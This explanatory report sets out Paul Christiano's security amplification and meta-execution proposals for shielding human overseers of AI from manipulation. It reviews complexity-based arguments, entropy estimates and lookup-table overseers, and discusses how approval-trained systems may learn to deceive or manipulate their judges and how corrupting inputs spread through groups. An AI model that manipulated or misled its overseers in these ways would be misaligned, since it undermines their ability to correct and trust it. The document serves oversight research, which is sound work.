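# Security amplification: can short inputs protect human judges from manipulation?

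## Why human judges are a weak point in AI oversight

Security amplification is Paul Christiano's proposal in AI safety research for making human judgment harder to manipulate. It would combine many copies of one judge into a group, organised so that an input that manipulates the group is much harder to find than one that manipulates a single judge. The copies could be people, but in most versions they are runs of a machine learning model that imitates a person. The main safeguard is that each copy sees only a very small piece of what the group is judging.

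Christiano finished a doctorate in learning theory in 2017, then ran OpenAI's language model alignment team, and by 2021 worked at the Alignment Research Center (Filan, 2021). (Alignment means getting an AI system to try to do what people want.) He first published the idea of security amplification on 26 October 2016. The AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers, republished it in early 2019 in the same series as *Capability amplification* (paulfchristiano, 2019). In a second essay, he argued that short inputs would be safe. *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (Saunders, 2018) examined that essay in April 2018.

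Ideas related to security amplification are still in use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) lists "amplified oversight" among Google DeepMind's defences against misaligned AI. The term covers many ways of helping people judge AI systems, most of which do not depend on short inputs.

### How an overseer's judgments train a system

A machine learning system improves by making attempts and receiving a signal of how good they were. In Go, a program can supply the signal because the rules determine who won. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, point out that most useful tasks have no such automatic signal, so a person has to provide one. The person can demonstrate the task, for instance by labelling images or steering a robot remotely, or can judge the system's outputs. When people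 judge outputs, developers typically collect many judgments, train a reward model to predict them, and then adjust the system until its outputs score well with that model.

The person in this role is usually called the overseer, as is a model that developers have trained to imitate that person. The system learns what a good answer is only from the overseer's judgments, so if the overseer likes a bad answer, the system learns to give bad answers of that kind.

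Some tasks are too large for any one person to judge. Christiano and colleagues give economic policy and the security of a big computer network as examples. An overseer could wait several years and judge a policy by economic growth, but a system that gets feedback years late learns very slowly.

### Amplification and distillation

Christiano proposes getting around this by giving the overseer, H, copies of the current AI system, X, as assistants. To answer a hard question, H asks X a helpful subquestion, reads the answer, and then thinks of another. After a fixed number of subquestions, H answers the original question. Christiano and colleagues write Amplifyᴴ(X) for H working with several copies of X. This step is called amplification, and it lets the copies together do what one copy cannot. In the next step, distillation, X learns to produce in one go the answers that the slower group produced.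 H then repeats the process with the improved X as assistant.

One of the toy problems in the 2018 paper shows how the loop increases what H and X can do. Each of the numbers 1 to 64 has an arrow leading to one of the 64, and no two arrows lead to the same number. The task is to find where you end up after starting at a given number and following, say, 64 arrows. Suppose H can follow only one arrow. At first X answers at random, so H works alone, and X learns from H to follow one arrow. Now H can follow two by asking X where the arrow from 5 leads, getting the answer 19, asking where the arrow from 19 leads, and reporting the result. X learns to answer two-arrow questions directly, which lets H answer four-arrow questions, again with two queries. After six rounds of doubling, H can follow 64 arrows.

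On five toy problems of this sort, Christiano and colleagues found that X learned almost as quickly as a system trained on the correct answers. X needed tens of thousands of demonstrations of how to split a question, while the other system needed tens of millions of correct answers. However, a hand-coded program played the part of H in these experiments, and Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves open whether people can split up real tasks. The experiments also don't test manipulation, since a hand-coded program doesn't respond to flattery or threats.

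If everything goes well, X approximates the work of an exponentially large team made up of copies of one person, H. With two subquestions per question and twenty rounds, the team would have about two million members (2²¹ − 1).

### What the system inherits

An input that makes a person behave badly will also make a good imitation of that person behave badly, because otherwise the imitation would be less accurate. A developer who trains a model to copy a human judge should therefore expect it to pick up the judge's blind spots along with the judge's good sense, and more accurate training will reproduce those blind spots more closely.

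Christiano lists several ways human judgment can go badly wrong: trickery, threats, bugs in the interface that collects the judgment, and weirdness. A fallacious proof might look sound, a message might contain a threat to harm someone unless the overseer approves it, or an answer might be so long that its worst part never appears on the screen. For weirdness, he alludes to Neal Stephenson's 1992 novel *Snow Crash*, in which seeing a certain image wrecks the viewer's mind. Christiano does not claim to know which of these would matter most. He reasons from computer security, where complicated systems usually turn out to have many holes, and he sees no reason to expect that people have fewer.

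A system trained to earn the overseer's approval, rather than to copy the overseer, is exposed to the same weaknesses, because even a very rare flaw in H's judgment can end up dominating what the system does. Suppose that one possible answer in a million would trick H into giving full marks to something worthless. Someone who reads ten random answers will almost certainly not see one, but a search through ten million has a better than 99.99% chance of finding at least one. If the search keeps whichever answer scores highest, there is an excellent chance that it will keep a worthless one. Real training is more efficient than blind search, because each adjustment moves the system towards whatever scored well before.

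Selecting a system for high marks can be enough to make it manipulate its judges, even if it doesn't want to manipulate anyone. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a system trained to maximise the satisfaction its users report, which may learn to keep up fraudulent appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) argue in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* that very capable systems, if trained like today's best models, could learn to act deceptively because deception earns more reward. This is a forecast based on how the training works, and it is stronger than Christiano needs, since he relies only on the claim that a powerful search finds the cases where the judge is unreasonable.

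### Corrupting inputs and misleading inputs

Suppose an AI system submits a computer program and the overseer has to say whether it is safe to run. The comments in the code might contain an argument so effective that the overseer approves the program despite knowing what it does. This is a corrupting input, which makes the overseer stop cooperating. The program might instead hide a back door so well that an honest, careful overseer misses it. This is a misleading input, which leads an overseer who is still cooperating to give a wrong answer. The distinction and both labels are original to this reference.

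In the second essay, Christiano defines an "attack" as a sequence of messages that causes an agent to stop behaving cooperatively. The agent is then no longer corrigible, by which he means honestly trying to help the user and to keep the user in control. This definition covers inputs that corrupt the agent but not inputs that only mislead it. His 2016 essay set a looser standard, counting an input as bad if the judge failed to do even roughly what we want, and a well-made falsehood can also meet that standard.

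A misled overseer still answers follow-up questions truthfully and admits doubts, so a colleague has some chance of catching the mistake, while a corrupted overseer may lie about its reasons or try to hide the problem. Training for approval rewards misleading and corrupting inputs equally, because the judge gives the same high mark in both cases. A scheme that blocked every corrupting input could still train a system on many honest errors.

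### Random failures and shared failures

Judges can also go wrong without any bad input. Christiano imagines that on one day in a million he might feel an irresistible urge to watch the world burn. Reliability amplification is the task of combining copies of a judge to make such random failures rarer, say one day in a billion. This looks feasible because the copies can vote. If ten copies vote, each fails independently one time in a hundred, and even a tie counts as a failure, the group fails about once in 40 million votes.

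If all ten copies of Christiano see the same clever argument for sabotaging the group, and the argument works on him, all ten will vote for sabotage. The calculation above depended on the failures being independent, but here they have a common cause, so even a thousand copies would do no better.

Security amplification is meant to address this second kind of failure. Christiano measures a judge's security by how hard it is to find an input on which the judge behaves badly, and he wants each round of amplification to multiply that difficulty. Doubling the work each round would make a bad input about a thousand times harder to find after ten rounds, whereas adding the original amount of work each round would make it only eleven times harder, which a determined search could probably manage. The method also has to work without anyone identifying the weakness, because the adversary may be cleverer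 than the judges.

Christiano would alternate security amplification with distillation, which trains a new model to imitate the group. Each new model would have fewer human weaknesses than the last, and the next round would build its group from that model. Without distillation, each round would nest groups inside more groups, and the compute needed to run them would grow exponentially.

Christiano describes two limits to the plan. First, the initial judge must already be fairly secure, because the process cannot work if ordinary, random inputs often cause failure. He thinks people are secure enough. Second, the process removes only the weaknesses that came from the human. Training may introduce others into a learned model, and developers would have to deal with those separately.

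### How corruption spreads between copies

The members of an amplified group send subquestions to their assistants and get answers back. Saunders describes how a single corrupted copy can try to pass the attack on through these messages. For example, a copy might be summarising one chapter of a long report when it reads an argument that persuades it to sabotage the work. It can put the same argument into its summary. If the argument also persuades the copy that asked for the summary, that copy can send it to its own superior and to all of its other assistants. If the group's answers then become training data, distillation could build the corruption into the next version of X.

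Saunders notes that the first copy may go bad because somebody planted an attack in the input or by chance, and that this becomes more likely as the group grows. If each member of the earlier team of two million works for one day, and Christiano's figure of one bad day in a million holds, the probability that at least one member goes bad is more than 85%. Voting can tolerate a few bad members, but not if they can recruit others. In that case, reliability amplification depends on security amplification having worked first.

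Chance failures are probably a less dangerous starting point than manipulation, though. A copy that has been corrupted by an argument already has one that works on the other copies, while a copy that goes bad at random must first find one, which is hard if the overseer is reasonably secure.

Saunders classifies overseers by how much they may read. A high-bandwidth overseer may read as much of the input as the allotted time permits, which Saunders puts at anywhere from 15 minutes to a day. A low-bandwidth overseer may receive only inputs from a small, finite set, including both the original question and answers from other copies of the overseer.

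The restriction on answers limits contagion, because a long persuasive message cannot spread through a group in which nobody may read long messages. As Saunders understands him, Christiano believes a high-bandwidth overseer would probably become misaligned after some number of rounds, and he intends oversight to be low-bandwidth. Saunders says Christiano has not ruled out high-bandwidth oversight, because he thinks it may be possible to tolerate an insecure overseer and use other techniques to improve the final distilled system's worst-case behaviour. Saunders became more nervous about the approach, because someone now has to work out how to do serious thinking in pieces small enough for low-bandwidth oversight.

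## The case that short inputs are safe

Christiano accepts the drawbacks of low-bandwidth oversight because he thinks a small enough input cannot corrupt a careful person. He argues for this in his second essay.

### The argument in outline

Christiano's essay uses "query" to mean anything one party can ask another over a text channel, including follow-up messages. A large group can answer a complicated query by splitting it into simpler ones. Suppose a number measures each query's complexity. k_A is the complexity of the simplest attack on one person, meaning the simplest query that makes the person stop cooperating. k_0 is the complexity of the foundational queries, which are too simple to split. Christiano hopes that k_0 is lower than k_A. If it is, the group can keep splitting any query until every piece is below k_A. No query below k_A is an attack, so no member of the group ever encounters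 one.

Suppose, for illustration, that k_A is 40 and that each split yields pieces at least 3 units simpler than the original query. A query of complexity 42 might corrupt a person who read it alone, but the members of a group would see only pieces of complexity 39 or less. An attacker would need a query of complexity 43 to put a piece of complexity 40 in front of any member. If the members are themselves groups, the attacker would need 46, and each further round of nesting adds 3. Christiano's measure of complexity is logarithmic, so each round makes the attacker's search eight times as long. He wants security amplification to multiply the difficulty in this way.

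Nobody has to know what the attack is, because the group splits every query in the same way.

Christiano lists five things that someone would have to supply to turn the hope into an argument:

- a procedure for breaking queries down
- a suitable definition of complexity
- a reason to think that every query above k_0 breaks into strictly simpler pieces
- a reason to think that every query below k_0 is safe
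- a reason to think that a group behaves corrigibly if all its members do.

The procedure he proposes is meta-execution, in which copies of the overseer pass around pointers to parts of the input instead of reading it whole. He regards the behaviour of groups as an important open question. Most of his detailed reasoning is about complexity and the safety of simple queries.

### Measuring the complexity of a query

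Christiano measures a query's complexity by its improbability rather than its length. He imagines that someone asks him to pick a query at random. He considers all the ways of picking one that are not actively evil, chooses one of these strategies at random, and follows it. To give illustrative figures, he might type random characters 5% of the time, ask about something in his own life 2% of the time, and work down through a hierarchy of possible questions 15% of the time, flipping a coin at each branch. The most important strategy, which he supposes he uses half the time, is to think of a random query and then pick a random subquery that would come up in answering it.

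Let µ(Q) be the probability that this process produces the query Q. Christiano defines the complexity of Q as

k(Q) = −log µ(Q).

Complexity is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. A query that comes up once in 1,024 draws has a complexity of 10 bits, and one that comes up once in a million draws has about 20. Each extra bit halves a query's probability, which doubles the expected number of random draws needed to find it.

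µ excludes every strategy that aims at harm, so it produces an attack only when an innocent query happens to have a corrupting effect. An adversary gets an attack by selecting for it, and k(Q) is the number of bits of selection this takes.

Most adversaries would be content with any attack that works, so Christiano extends the definition to cover a whole distribution of queries, η. The distribution's complexity is the largest value of log(η(Q)/µ(Q)) for any query Q. Suppose there are 1,024 attacks of 40 bits each, and the adversary uses them equally often. Each attack then has probability 2⁻¹⁰ under η and 2⁻⁴⁰ under µ, so the distribution has a complexity of only 30 bits. It is lower than 40 because someone drawing random queries from µ would come across one of the 1,024 about a thousand times sooner than any particular one. The overseer's safety therefore depends on how rare attacks are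 as a group, even if each one is very hard to find.

Christiano calls the definition provisional, writing that there is "no way that this is the right definition to use". He suggests, for instance, that it may be better to ignore very small differences between distributions, and he expects that others could improve on his version.

### When a piece is simpler than the whole

The definition does let us calculate when splitting works. Christiano's example is the subquery "when did [a] happen?", where [a] is some event. It could come up in answering many questions, such as whether the event was a cause of the Great Depression or whether it was a consequence of the Spanish flu. The more parent queries a subquery has, the more often µ produces it.

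Call the subquery Q′ and its possible parents Q₁, Q₂ and so on, and suppose that answering each parent involves N subqueries. Half of the time, µ draws a random query and then one of its subqueries. It draws the parent Qᵢ with probability µ(Qᵢ) and then picks Q′ with probability 1/N. Adding this up over all the parents gives

µ(Q′) ≥ Σ µ(Qᵢ) / 2N.

The subquery is simpler than a given parent if µ produces it more often than that parent. By the formula, this must happen whenever the parent accounts for less than 1/(2N) of the combined probability of all the parents. With 16 subqueries per query, 2N is 32, or 2⁵, so the guarantee applies when someone who sees only the subquery has less than a 1 in 32 chance of guessing which query it came from. This requires the subquery to omit about five bits of information about its parent.

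Suppose every parent has a complexity of 40 bits. If there are 1,024 of them, their combined probability is 2⁻³⁰, and dividing by 32 gives 2⁻³⁵, so the subquery has at most 35 bits. It leaves out ten bits of information and is at least five bits simpler than its parents. With 32 parents, the upper bound is 40 bits, the same as each parent's complexity. With a single parent, the bound is 45 bits, which is higher than the parent's complexity.

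An attacker wants the single-parent case. A subquery that quotes a distinctive passage of the input word for word identifies its parent almost completely, and if that passage is what causes the harm, splitting the input gives no protection. So the procedure has to break up distinctive passages in particular, because dividing a text into shorter stretches isn't enough.

Christiano thinks the real situation is better than the formula suggests, for two reasons. First, an attacker's query will usually come from a varied distribution, which gives each subquery more possible parents. Second, some subqueries are common regardless of their parents. For example, people ask what seven times eight is in many contexts, so that question would be simple under µ even if no larger query led to it.

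Christiano also thinks a better definition will need a way of splitting questions that makes the network linking subquestions to questions a "small set expander". In such a network, every small set of points has many links leading out of it. A few dangerous subquestions would then connect to a wide range of ordinary questions, and presumably an attacker could not reach them by a route that nobody else uses. He left this analysis for later and invited others to take it up.

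Even where splitting works, it may produce a very large number of subqueries. If each level of splitting shortens a query by five bits, reducing a 100-bit query to 25 bits takes fifteen levels. With 16 subqueries at every level, that makes 16¹⁵ pieces, or about 10¹⁸. Christiano relies on distillation to keep the number that must be run far smaller.

### How much text fits under the limit

The value of k_A depends on the person. Christiano has in mind a thoughtful futurist or AI researcher whose colleagues have briefed them on every problem they can think of. For such a person, he feels "pretty safe" assuming that 10⁸ queries would contain no attack, and "pretty unsafe" assuming the same of numbers like 10³⁰. He isn't sure where in between attacks would start to appear.

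10⁸ corresponds to 26.6 bits and 10³⁰ to 99.7 bits. If attacks start just above the lower figure, every foundational query has to fit into less than about 27 bits. The higher figure would allow nearly four times as much.

Saunders converts these sizes into more familiar units in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*. He equates the range with 6 to 24 pixels of a greyscale image that has 16 shades, which is right because each pixel takes four bits. He also equates it with 2 to 7 words chosen freely from a vocabulary of 10,000, which is right too, since there are exactly 10⁸ such two-word phrases. His figure for arbitrary strings of lowercase letters is 5 to 20 letters. A letter takes 4.7 bits, so the upper number should be 21, although 20 is correct if the strings may contain spaces.

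His remaining figure, 10 to 38 words of typical English, looks too high. Ordinary English takes fewer bits per word than freely chosen words do, because a reader can often guess what comes next. Entropy measures this predictability as the average number of bits per letter or word in the most efficient possible encoding. Fitting 38 words into 99.7 bits would require English to have an entropy of only 2.6 bits per word.

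That number appears in Shannon's 1951 paper *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English*, but in bits per letter. Shannon calculated from tables of word frequencies that English has an entropy of 11.82 bits per word, then divided by an average word length of 4.5 letters to get 2.62 bits per letter. Dividing 26.6 and 99.7 by 2.62 gives 10 and 38, so Saunders may have used a figure for letters as though it were a figure for words.

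Other estimates all point to fewer words. The figure of 11.82 is too high for this purpose because it ignores word order. *Universal Entropy of Word Ordering Across Linguistic Families* (Montemurro and Zanette, 2011) measured how far a compression algorithm could shrink real texts and got 5.7 bits per word for English. Shuffling the words raised this to 9.1 because it removed the predictability that comes from word order.

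Another method is to have people guess a text one character at a time and count their guesses. Shannon reportedly used only his wife as a subject. Ren, Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii (2019), in *Entropy Rate Estimation for English via a Large Cognitive Experiment*, repeated his experiment online with 683 people and 172,954 predictions, and estimated about 1.22 bits per character. Language models can also make the predictions, and *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) gives a language-model estimate that works out at 0.9 to 1.2 bits per character. The table converts these rates to words, assuming 4.5 letters and a space per word.

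| Basis of the estimate | Bits per word | Words in 26.6 bits | Words in 99.7 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate implied by "10 to 38 words" | 2.6 | 10 | 38 |
| Compression of real texts | 5.7 | 5 | 17 |
| Language-model prediction | 5.1–6.8 | 4–5 | 15–20 |
| People guessing characters | 6.7 | 4 | 15 |
| Word frequencies, ignoring order | 11.8 | 2 | 8 |
| Free choice from 10,000 words | 13.3 | 2 | 7 |

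A better range is therefore about 5 to 17 words. Even this is too high for a short question that stands alone, because the opening of a text is the hardest part to predict. Shannon estimated that the first character carries between 3.2 and 4.0 bits, the tenth between 1.0 and 2.1, and the hundredth between 0.6 and 1.3. The sum of his figures from the start of a passage reaches 26.6 bits after somewhere between 10 and 18 characters, or two to three words. Shannon warned that these figures contained considerable sampling error, but text clearly becomes easier to predict as it goes on.

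The correction makes the safe end of the range less usable, but it doesn't affect Christiano's claim about safety, which he stated as a number of queries. A ten-word sentence can state a small problem, whereas 26.6 bits are only about enough for "when did the war end?"

### Testing a hundred million queries

Christiano thinks people could check the lower figure directly. Someone who writes a new query every 30 seconds for 40 hours a week produces roughly 200,000 in a year (about 250,000 if they work all 52 weeks). At 200,000 a year, 10⁸ queries would take 500 person-years.

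Christiano suspects that by favouring queries that look promising, the testers would find attacks 10 to 1,000 times as often as by random sampling. This would shorten the search to between half a person-year and 50 person-years. Dedicated red teams, which attack a system to find its weaknesses, could do the work, or developers could combine it with collecting training data. He would be surprised if such a search found an attack on a careful overseer. If it did, he thinks developers could probably strengthen the overseer against it.

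The expected speed-up depends on the testers having some idea of what they are looking for. They can favour queries that contain threats or odd arguments, because they know that these sometimes work on people. Their choices may be no better than random at finding a weakness that nobody has imagined, in which case the testing would again take 500 person-years.

Finding no attacks in 10⁸ random draws from µ would also not rule out attacks that an adversary could find. If attacks make up one in 10⁸ of the queries that µ produces, the chance that all the draws miss them is (1 − 10⁻⁸) raised to the power 10⁸, or about 37%. If attacks make up one in 10¹⁰, the chance is about 99%. After 10⁸ draws without an attack, the testers could say with 95% confidence only that attacks make up less than about three in 10⁸ of the queries from µ, which corresponds to 25 bits of selection. An adversary able to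 apply 33 bits could still find the one-in-10¹⁰ attack. To have a 95% chance of finding it themselves, the testers would need 3 × 10¹⁰ random draws, or 150,000 person-years of work.

Developers can instead check every possible input if the set is finite. For example, if they limit the overseer to two-word phrases from a fixed vocabulary of 10,000, they can check all 10⁸ phrases. This takes the same 500 person-years but leaves no chance of having missed a phrase, so an adversary can't find an unchecked one however long they search.

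The two tests are more similar than they look. Probabilities can't add up to more than one, so at most 10⁸ different queries can each have a probability of 10⁻⁸ or more. Limiting complexity to 26.6 bits therefore limits the overseer to a set of at most 10⁸ queries. But nobody can write this set down, because µ describes what would happen if Christiano picked queries in every benign way he could think of. Developers could choose a more convenient list, such as two-word phrases, but the calculation about parents and subqueries applies to complexity under µ, so it doesn't show that splitting a query will produce pieces on that list.

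Either test also needs a way to recognise failure. A corrupted overseer may hide its corruption, so the testers can't rely on its own report and need to compare its behaviour with what a cooperative person would have done. Honest mistakes don't count as corruption. For example, an honest person in a hurry might well say that 3,599 is prime, although it is 59 times 61. A search through 10⁸ queries would find a great many inputs that cause such mistakes, and Christiano's k_A doesn't count any of them.

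### Replacing the human with a lookup table

Saunders points out that if the set of inputs is finite, developers could record the person's response to each one in a lookup table, then use the table in place of the person. At 100 bytes per response, a table for 10⁸ inputs would take up 10 gigabytes, which fits easily on a laptop. No one could build a table for 10³⁰ inputs in practice, since even at one byte per response it would fill a million trillion one-terabyte drives.

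The table has to cover whole sequences of messages, because a person who remembers earlier messages responds to all of them together. If a copy reads one word from a vocabulary of 10,000 and then gets a one-word reply from the same vocabulary, there are already 10⁸ possible sequences.

For security, a table has advantages over a person. It doesn't get tired, and a series of messages can't gradually wear it down. Several people can examine a suspicious entry for as long as they like and correct it before any system uses it. The finite set is attractive in large part because the developers can inspect all of the overseer's behaviour in advance.

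The drawback is that all of the group's intelligence has to come from how it combines the entries. Saunders concludes that anyone who doubts that copies of a lookup table could do a task should also doubt that a low-bandwidth overseer could do it. The idea that a lookup table could do complex tasks is less absurd than it sounds, since a computer processor can carry out only a few kinds of simple instruction, yet it can run any program when given enough of them in the right order. It is much less clear that a table of human responses to tiny questions could support good judgment in the same way, because no one has written the program that would combine them.

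Christiano accepts this picture. He describes an "impoverished overseer" who can respond only to the billion most common queries, ten times the number he feels safe about. The overseer would lose some human abilities, such as translating a whole sentence by ear. Christiano cares whether enough copies of the overseer could still form groups of unlimited sophistication, given that they could learn to draw on outside information and expertise. If they could, the simple queries would form a "core" for reasoning.

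If human reasoning can do the job at all, a core must exist, because the set of all questions a person can put into words in a lifetime would be one. The hard part is finding a small one. Assuming that amplification works well, Christiano gives even odds on whether it will use an explicit core that researchers understand or a messy one learned from people. He adds that an explicit core could make it much easier to verify that a trained system behaves as it should.

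### Why short and simple are different

This report has so far described small inputs as short, but a query's length does not determine its complexity. A string of twelve random lowercase letters has a complexity of more than 56 bits. The Lord's Prayer is dozens of words long, but a person trying to think of a text at random might easily think of it, so µ would produce it far more often than the twelve letters, which makes it less complex.

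Ordinary prose shows the same thing less dramatically. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) had four language models predict text from the web and other sources, and measured how many bits were needed to encode each additional character. This number kept falling slowly as the models saw more of the text, out to about 10,000 characters, and for web text it showed no sign of levelling off. With more context, the models could predict a growing share of the text almost with certainty. Poems needed more bits per character than web pages or encyclopedia articles, and the number for poems seemed to level off. Two passages of equal length can therefore differ a good deal in complexity, and doubling a passage's length usually less than doubles its complexity.

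Christiano's argument is about complexity, so a limit on length is a poor way to apply it. A rule that no one may read more than twelve letters would still allow about 10¹⁷ different strings, a billion times as many as he feels safe about. Nearly all of them are strings that no benign process would have produced during testing, and they could include a bizarre phrase that corrupts people, if one exists. Five words picked freely from a vocabulary of 10,000 already come to 66 bits, well inside the range where Christiano is unsure.

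A limit on complexity would exclude a phrase like that but might admit a famous speech, because the testers would probably have come across the speech. If the lookup table's entries are the common queries, it enforces this limit without anyone calculating µ for each new query, because the overseer never responds to a query that isn't in the table.

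## How meta-execution hides the whole input from each person

A person who divides a document into parts normally has to read it first, which exposes them to any attack it contains. Christiano's procedure, meta-execution, avoids this by having copies of the overseer work with labels for parts of the document. A copy can ask about a part, or pass the part's label to another copy, without reading the text.

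### Messages and pointers

Everything in meta-execution is either a copy of the overseer or a message. A message is text that may contain pointers. A pointer is a label, such as [x], that stands for another message or a copy of the overseer. The message behind a pointer can contain more pointers, so one line of text can be the top of a tree of messages that contains a whole book.

Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* shows an ordinary question in this form. (Ought, a research organisation, ran experiments on dividing intellectual work among many people.) The top message reads "the question that starts with word [a] and continues with words [b]". Opening [a] gives a message about a word that starts with letter [c] and continues with letters [d], and opening [c] gives the letter R. Someone who sees only the top message knows there is a question but not what it is about.

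The work begins with a message that asks, in effect, "what should be done?" In full, it asks what an agent in state [red] should do after receiving input [blue]. [blue] stands for the entire input, and [red] for whatever the system remembers from before. The copy that receives this message has four basic operations:

- open a pointer and see the message behind it
- create a fresh copy of the overseer and get a pointer to it
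- send a message to a copy and see the reply
- reply to whoever asked the question, which ends this copy's part in the work.

A copy can put pointers into the messages it sends. For example, it might ask another copy "which of [x] and [y] is longer?" without having opened either. The first copy's eventual reply describes the action the whole system should take.

Ought distinguishes the use of pointers from meta-execution. Pointers let a group handle an input too large for any one member, such as a list of a million items to sort. But in Ought's example of summarising a novel, the person in charge opens one sentence after another and so reads the author's own words in order. With meta-execution added, whenever a copy of H would have faced a question directly, a group of copies instead works out what someone facing that question should do, and the group receives the question only as pointers.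 Ought suggests that if H would have malfunctioned on seeing the question, the group may avoid this by analysing it piece by piece.

The extra layer multiplies the work because every step of the original task becomes a tree of smaller steps. If a task takes 1,000 steps, and the group needs 1,000 smaller steps to choose each one, the total is a million. A third layer at the same rate brings it to a billion.

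The four operations let a copy open every pointer in turn and so read the whole input. The protection therefore also depends on limiting how much any one copy sees in total, including what it remembers from earlier messages.

### Fixed objects and a fixed budget

Nobody can alter a message after writing it. If a copy of the overseer sends the request "sort the list [purple]", it gets back a new message with a pointer, [black], to the sorted list, and [purple] still refers to the unsorted list. The copies can't be altered either. When copy A answers a question, the system keeps A as it was and adds a second copy, A′, which remembers the exchange. Anyone with a pointer to A can still put a new question to A, which has never seen the first one. This helps security because a message that corrupts A′ leaves A unharmed.

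Only software can be saved and restored like this. With human workers, Ought proposes that a new person take over at each step and rely on the written record. The group then loses anything the previous worker had in mind but didn't write down.

Christiano chose fixed objects so that the copies wouldn't have to agree on how to use them. If any copy could change a shared object, each copy would have to know what the others expected of that object, and the overseer would have to understand all these expectations before the work began. With fixed objects, a copy only has to answer its own question accurately and helpfully.

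The first copy also receives a budget, for example 10⁹ operations. Opening a pointer or sending a message uses one operation. A copy that sends a message must include part of its remaining budget, and the recipient can return whatever it doesn't use. A copy with no budget left has to reply immediately, though it can explain in its reply why it ran out and ask for more.

### Reading out the answer

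The final answer is itself a message full of pointers, and something has to turn it into ordinary text. If one copy did this by opening all the pointers, it would read the entire answer, including any attack still in it.

The system instead requests the answer one character at a time. It gets the first character of the string, then the rest of the string. It identifies each character by its number in ASCII, a standard code for letters and symbols, and finds that number through questions such as "is it zero?" and "is it even or odd?" The system can reduce all of these to yes/no questions, and it repeats a question if the reply is neither "yes" nor "no".

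Christiano doesn't spell out the arithmetic, but repeated halving would work. The letter "y" is represented by the number 121. Halving it repeatedly and rounding down gives 60, 30, 15, 7, 3, 1 and 0. The sequence of odd and even numbers identifies 121, and finding it takes 15 questions, seven about whether a number is odd or even and eight about whether it is zero. An answer of 1,000 characters would need roughly 15,000 questions.

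The system can store its new state as it is, because the state is a message that later copies will handle through pointers.

### One sentence from root to leaf

Wei Dai, who has criticised the proposal in detail, asked Christiano to show how a group would work out the meaning of a twenty-word sentence. It begins "Some of the undisciplined children in his class", and the other twelve words say that they were unable to sit still for long.

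The copy at the root sees only a request for the meaning of the sentence with the list of words [X]. It goes through the 19 ways of dividing the list in two. It can do this without opening any of the words, since it only needs to make two new lists out of the old one. The division after the eighth word separates the part about the children, [a], from the part about sitting still, [b].

For each division, the root copy asks three questions:

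1. What are the most plausible meanings of the phrase with words [a], and how plausible is each?
2. What are they for the phrase with words [b]?
3. For each pair made up of one meaning from [a] and one from [b], what could the two phrases mean together, and how plausible is that?

The answers also contain pointers. The first might be "a noun phrase that refers to [y] and whose use implies [x]", and the second "a verb phrase that implies [z] and says [w] of its subject". A copy can combine these into "a phrase implying [x] and [z], and saying that [y] satisfies [w]". The copy understands the grammar without learning that [y] has anything to do with children.

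Christiano works out only this top level. If the process continued in the same way, another copy would split [a] into smaller phrases, and others would split those, until a copy at a leaf of the tree was asked to list the likely meanings of a single word, such as "children". That copy could think of sentences containing the word, but it couldn't tell whether any of them was the one under discussion.

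The group also has to judge which overall meaning is most plausible. Copies can ask what would follow if the sentence were true, whether the speaker would have said the same thing another way, and how often people want to express such an idea. These questions bring some of the content back together. As an example of a small question that could help, Christiano suggests asking for facts that relate humans, age and the ocean. A copy might reply that young humans do not know how to swim in the ocean. For this sentence, a similar question could ask for facts that relate children to sitting still.

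The table follows one path through the work. The last row is an illustration of the kind of question the group might ask.

| Task | What the copy sees | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Divide the sentence | A request about "the sentence with list of words [X]" | All twenty words |
| Interpret the first part | A request about "the phrase with list of words [a]" | The eight words in [a] and everything in [b] |
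| Explain one word | "children" | The other nineteen words |
| Combine the two parts | A noun phrase referring to [y] and a verb phrase saying [w] | Who [y] is and what [w] says |
| Judge plausibility | "Do children find it hard to sit still?" | The sentence's own wording |

Christiano says that working through the whole tree is exponentially slow. If every copy tries every division and none reuses an answer, a phrase of n words leads to 3ⁿ⁻¹ requests for the meaning of a phrase. For twenty words that is 1.16 billion, which already exceeds the budget of 10⁹ operations. But most of these requests are repeats, because the sentence contains only 210 different unbroken stretches of words, with 1,330 ways in total to divide a stretch in two. Since messages never change, the group could store and reuse each answer. Distillation saves work in a similar way.

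Dai had picked the sentence because it is subtly ambiguous. Literally, it means that some of the undisciplined children were unable to sit still, but it might also mean that the undisciplined children in general tended to be like this. A fluent reader may simply notice both meanings, but Christiano wasn't sure the group could find the second without searching a very large database for similar usage, or searching systematically for nearby meanings that a speaker might have confused with the first.

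### What the attacker now has to overcome

When an overseer reads an input directly, the attacker chooses every word the overseer sees. In meta-execution, only the copies at the leaves see the attacker's own words, and each sees very few of them. The other copies see messages written by members of the group.

What most copies see therefore depends both on the input, which the attacker controls, and on the other copies, who try not to create any message that would make a copy fail. Christiano hopes that the attacker will have to do extra work to overcome their efforts, because an input must still cause harm after cautious people have taken it apart and described it in their own terms.

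Nobody has identified the human judges' weaknesses, so they can only take general precautions. They can treat the input with suspicion and randomly vary how they express what they find in it.

Pointers also help with the calculation in Christiano's second essay, *Universality and security amplification*, where a subquery becomes simpler if it could have come from many parents. A request about "the sentence with list of words [X]" could have come from any sentence. Ought makes a related point about efficiency, that the group can reuse an action in many contexts if the action doesn't depend on all of the hidden content.

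Christiano tests the idea on three imagined weaknesses. He says he can't show convincingly that meta-execution would deal with any of them, and only tries to explain why he finds it plausible.

### A magic phrase

Suppose the overseer fails badly whenever it sees the words "not playing solitaire". Christiano makes the case harder by supposing that just thinking of the phrase is enough to cause the failure. Revealing the letters one at a time would then not protect the overseer, because at "not playing so…" it might guess the ending and fail.

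A capable enough group might discover this weakness and guard against it. Christiano doesn't count that as a solution, because he wants security to improve even while the group is too weak to find the problem.

Under meta-execution, the phrase would arrive as a string with a list of characters [x]. One copy could turn this into a list of words, each represented by a copy that has seen that word and can answer questions about it. Others could build the meaning as "[x] satisfies property [y]", where [y] is "does not satisfy the property [z]", [z] is "is currently performing action [w]", and [w] leads to the card game. The group could represent the idea without any member seeing the three words together.

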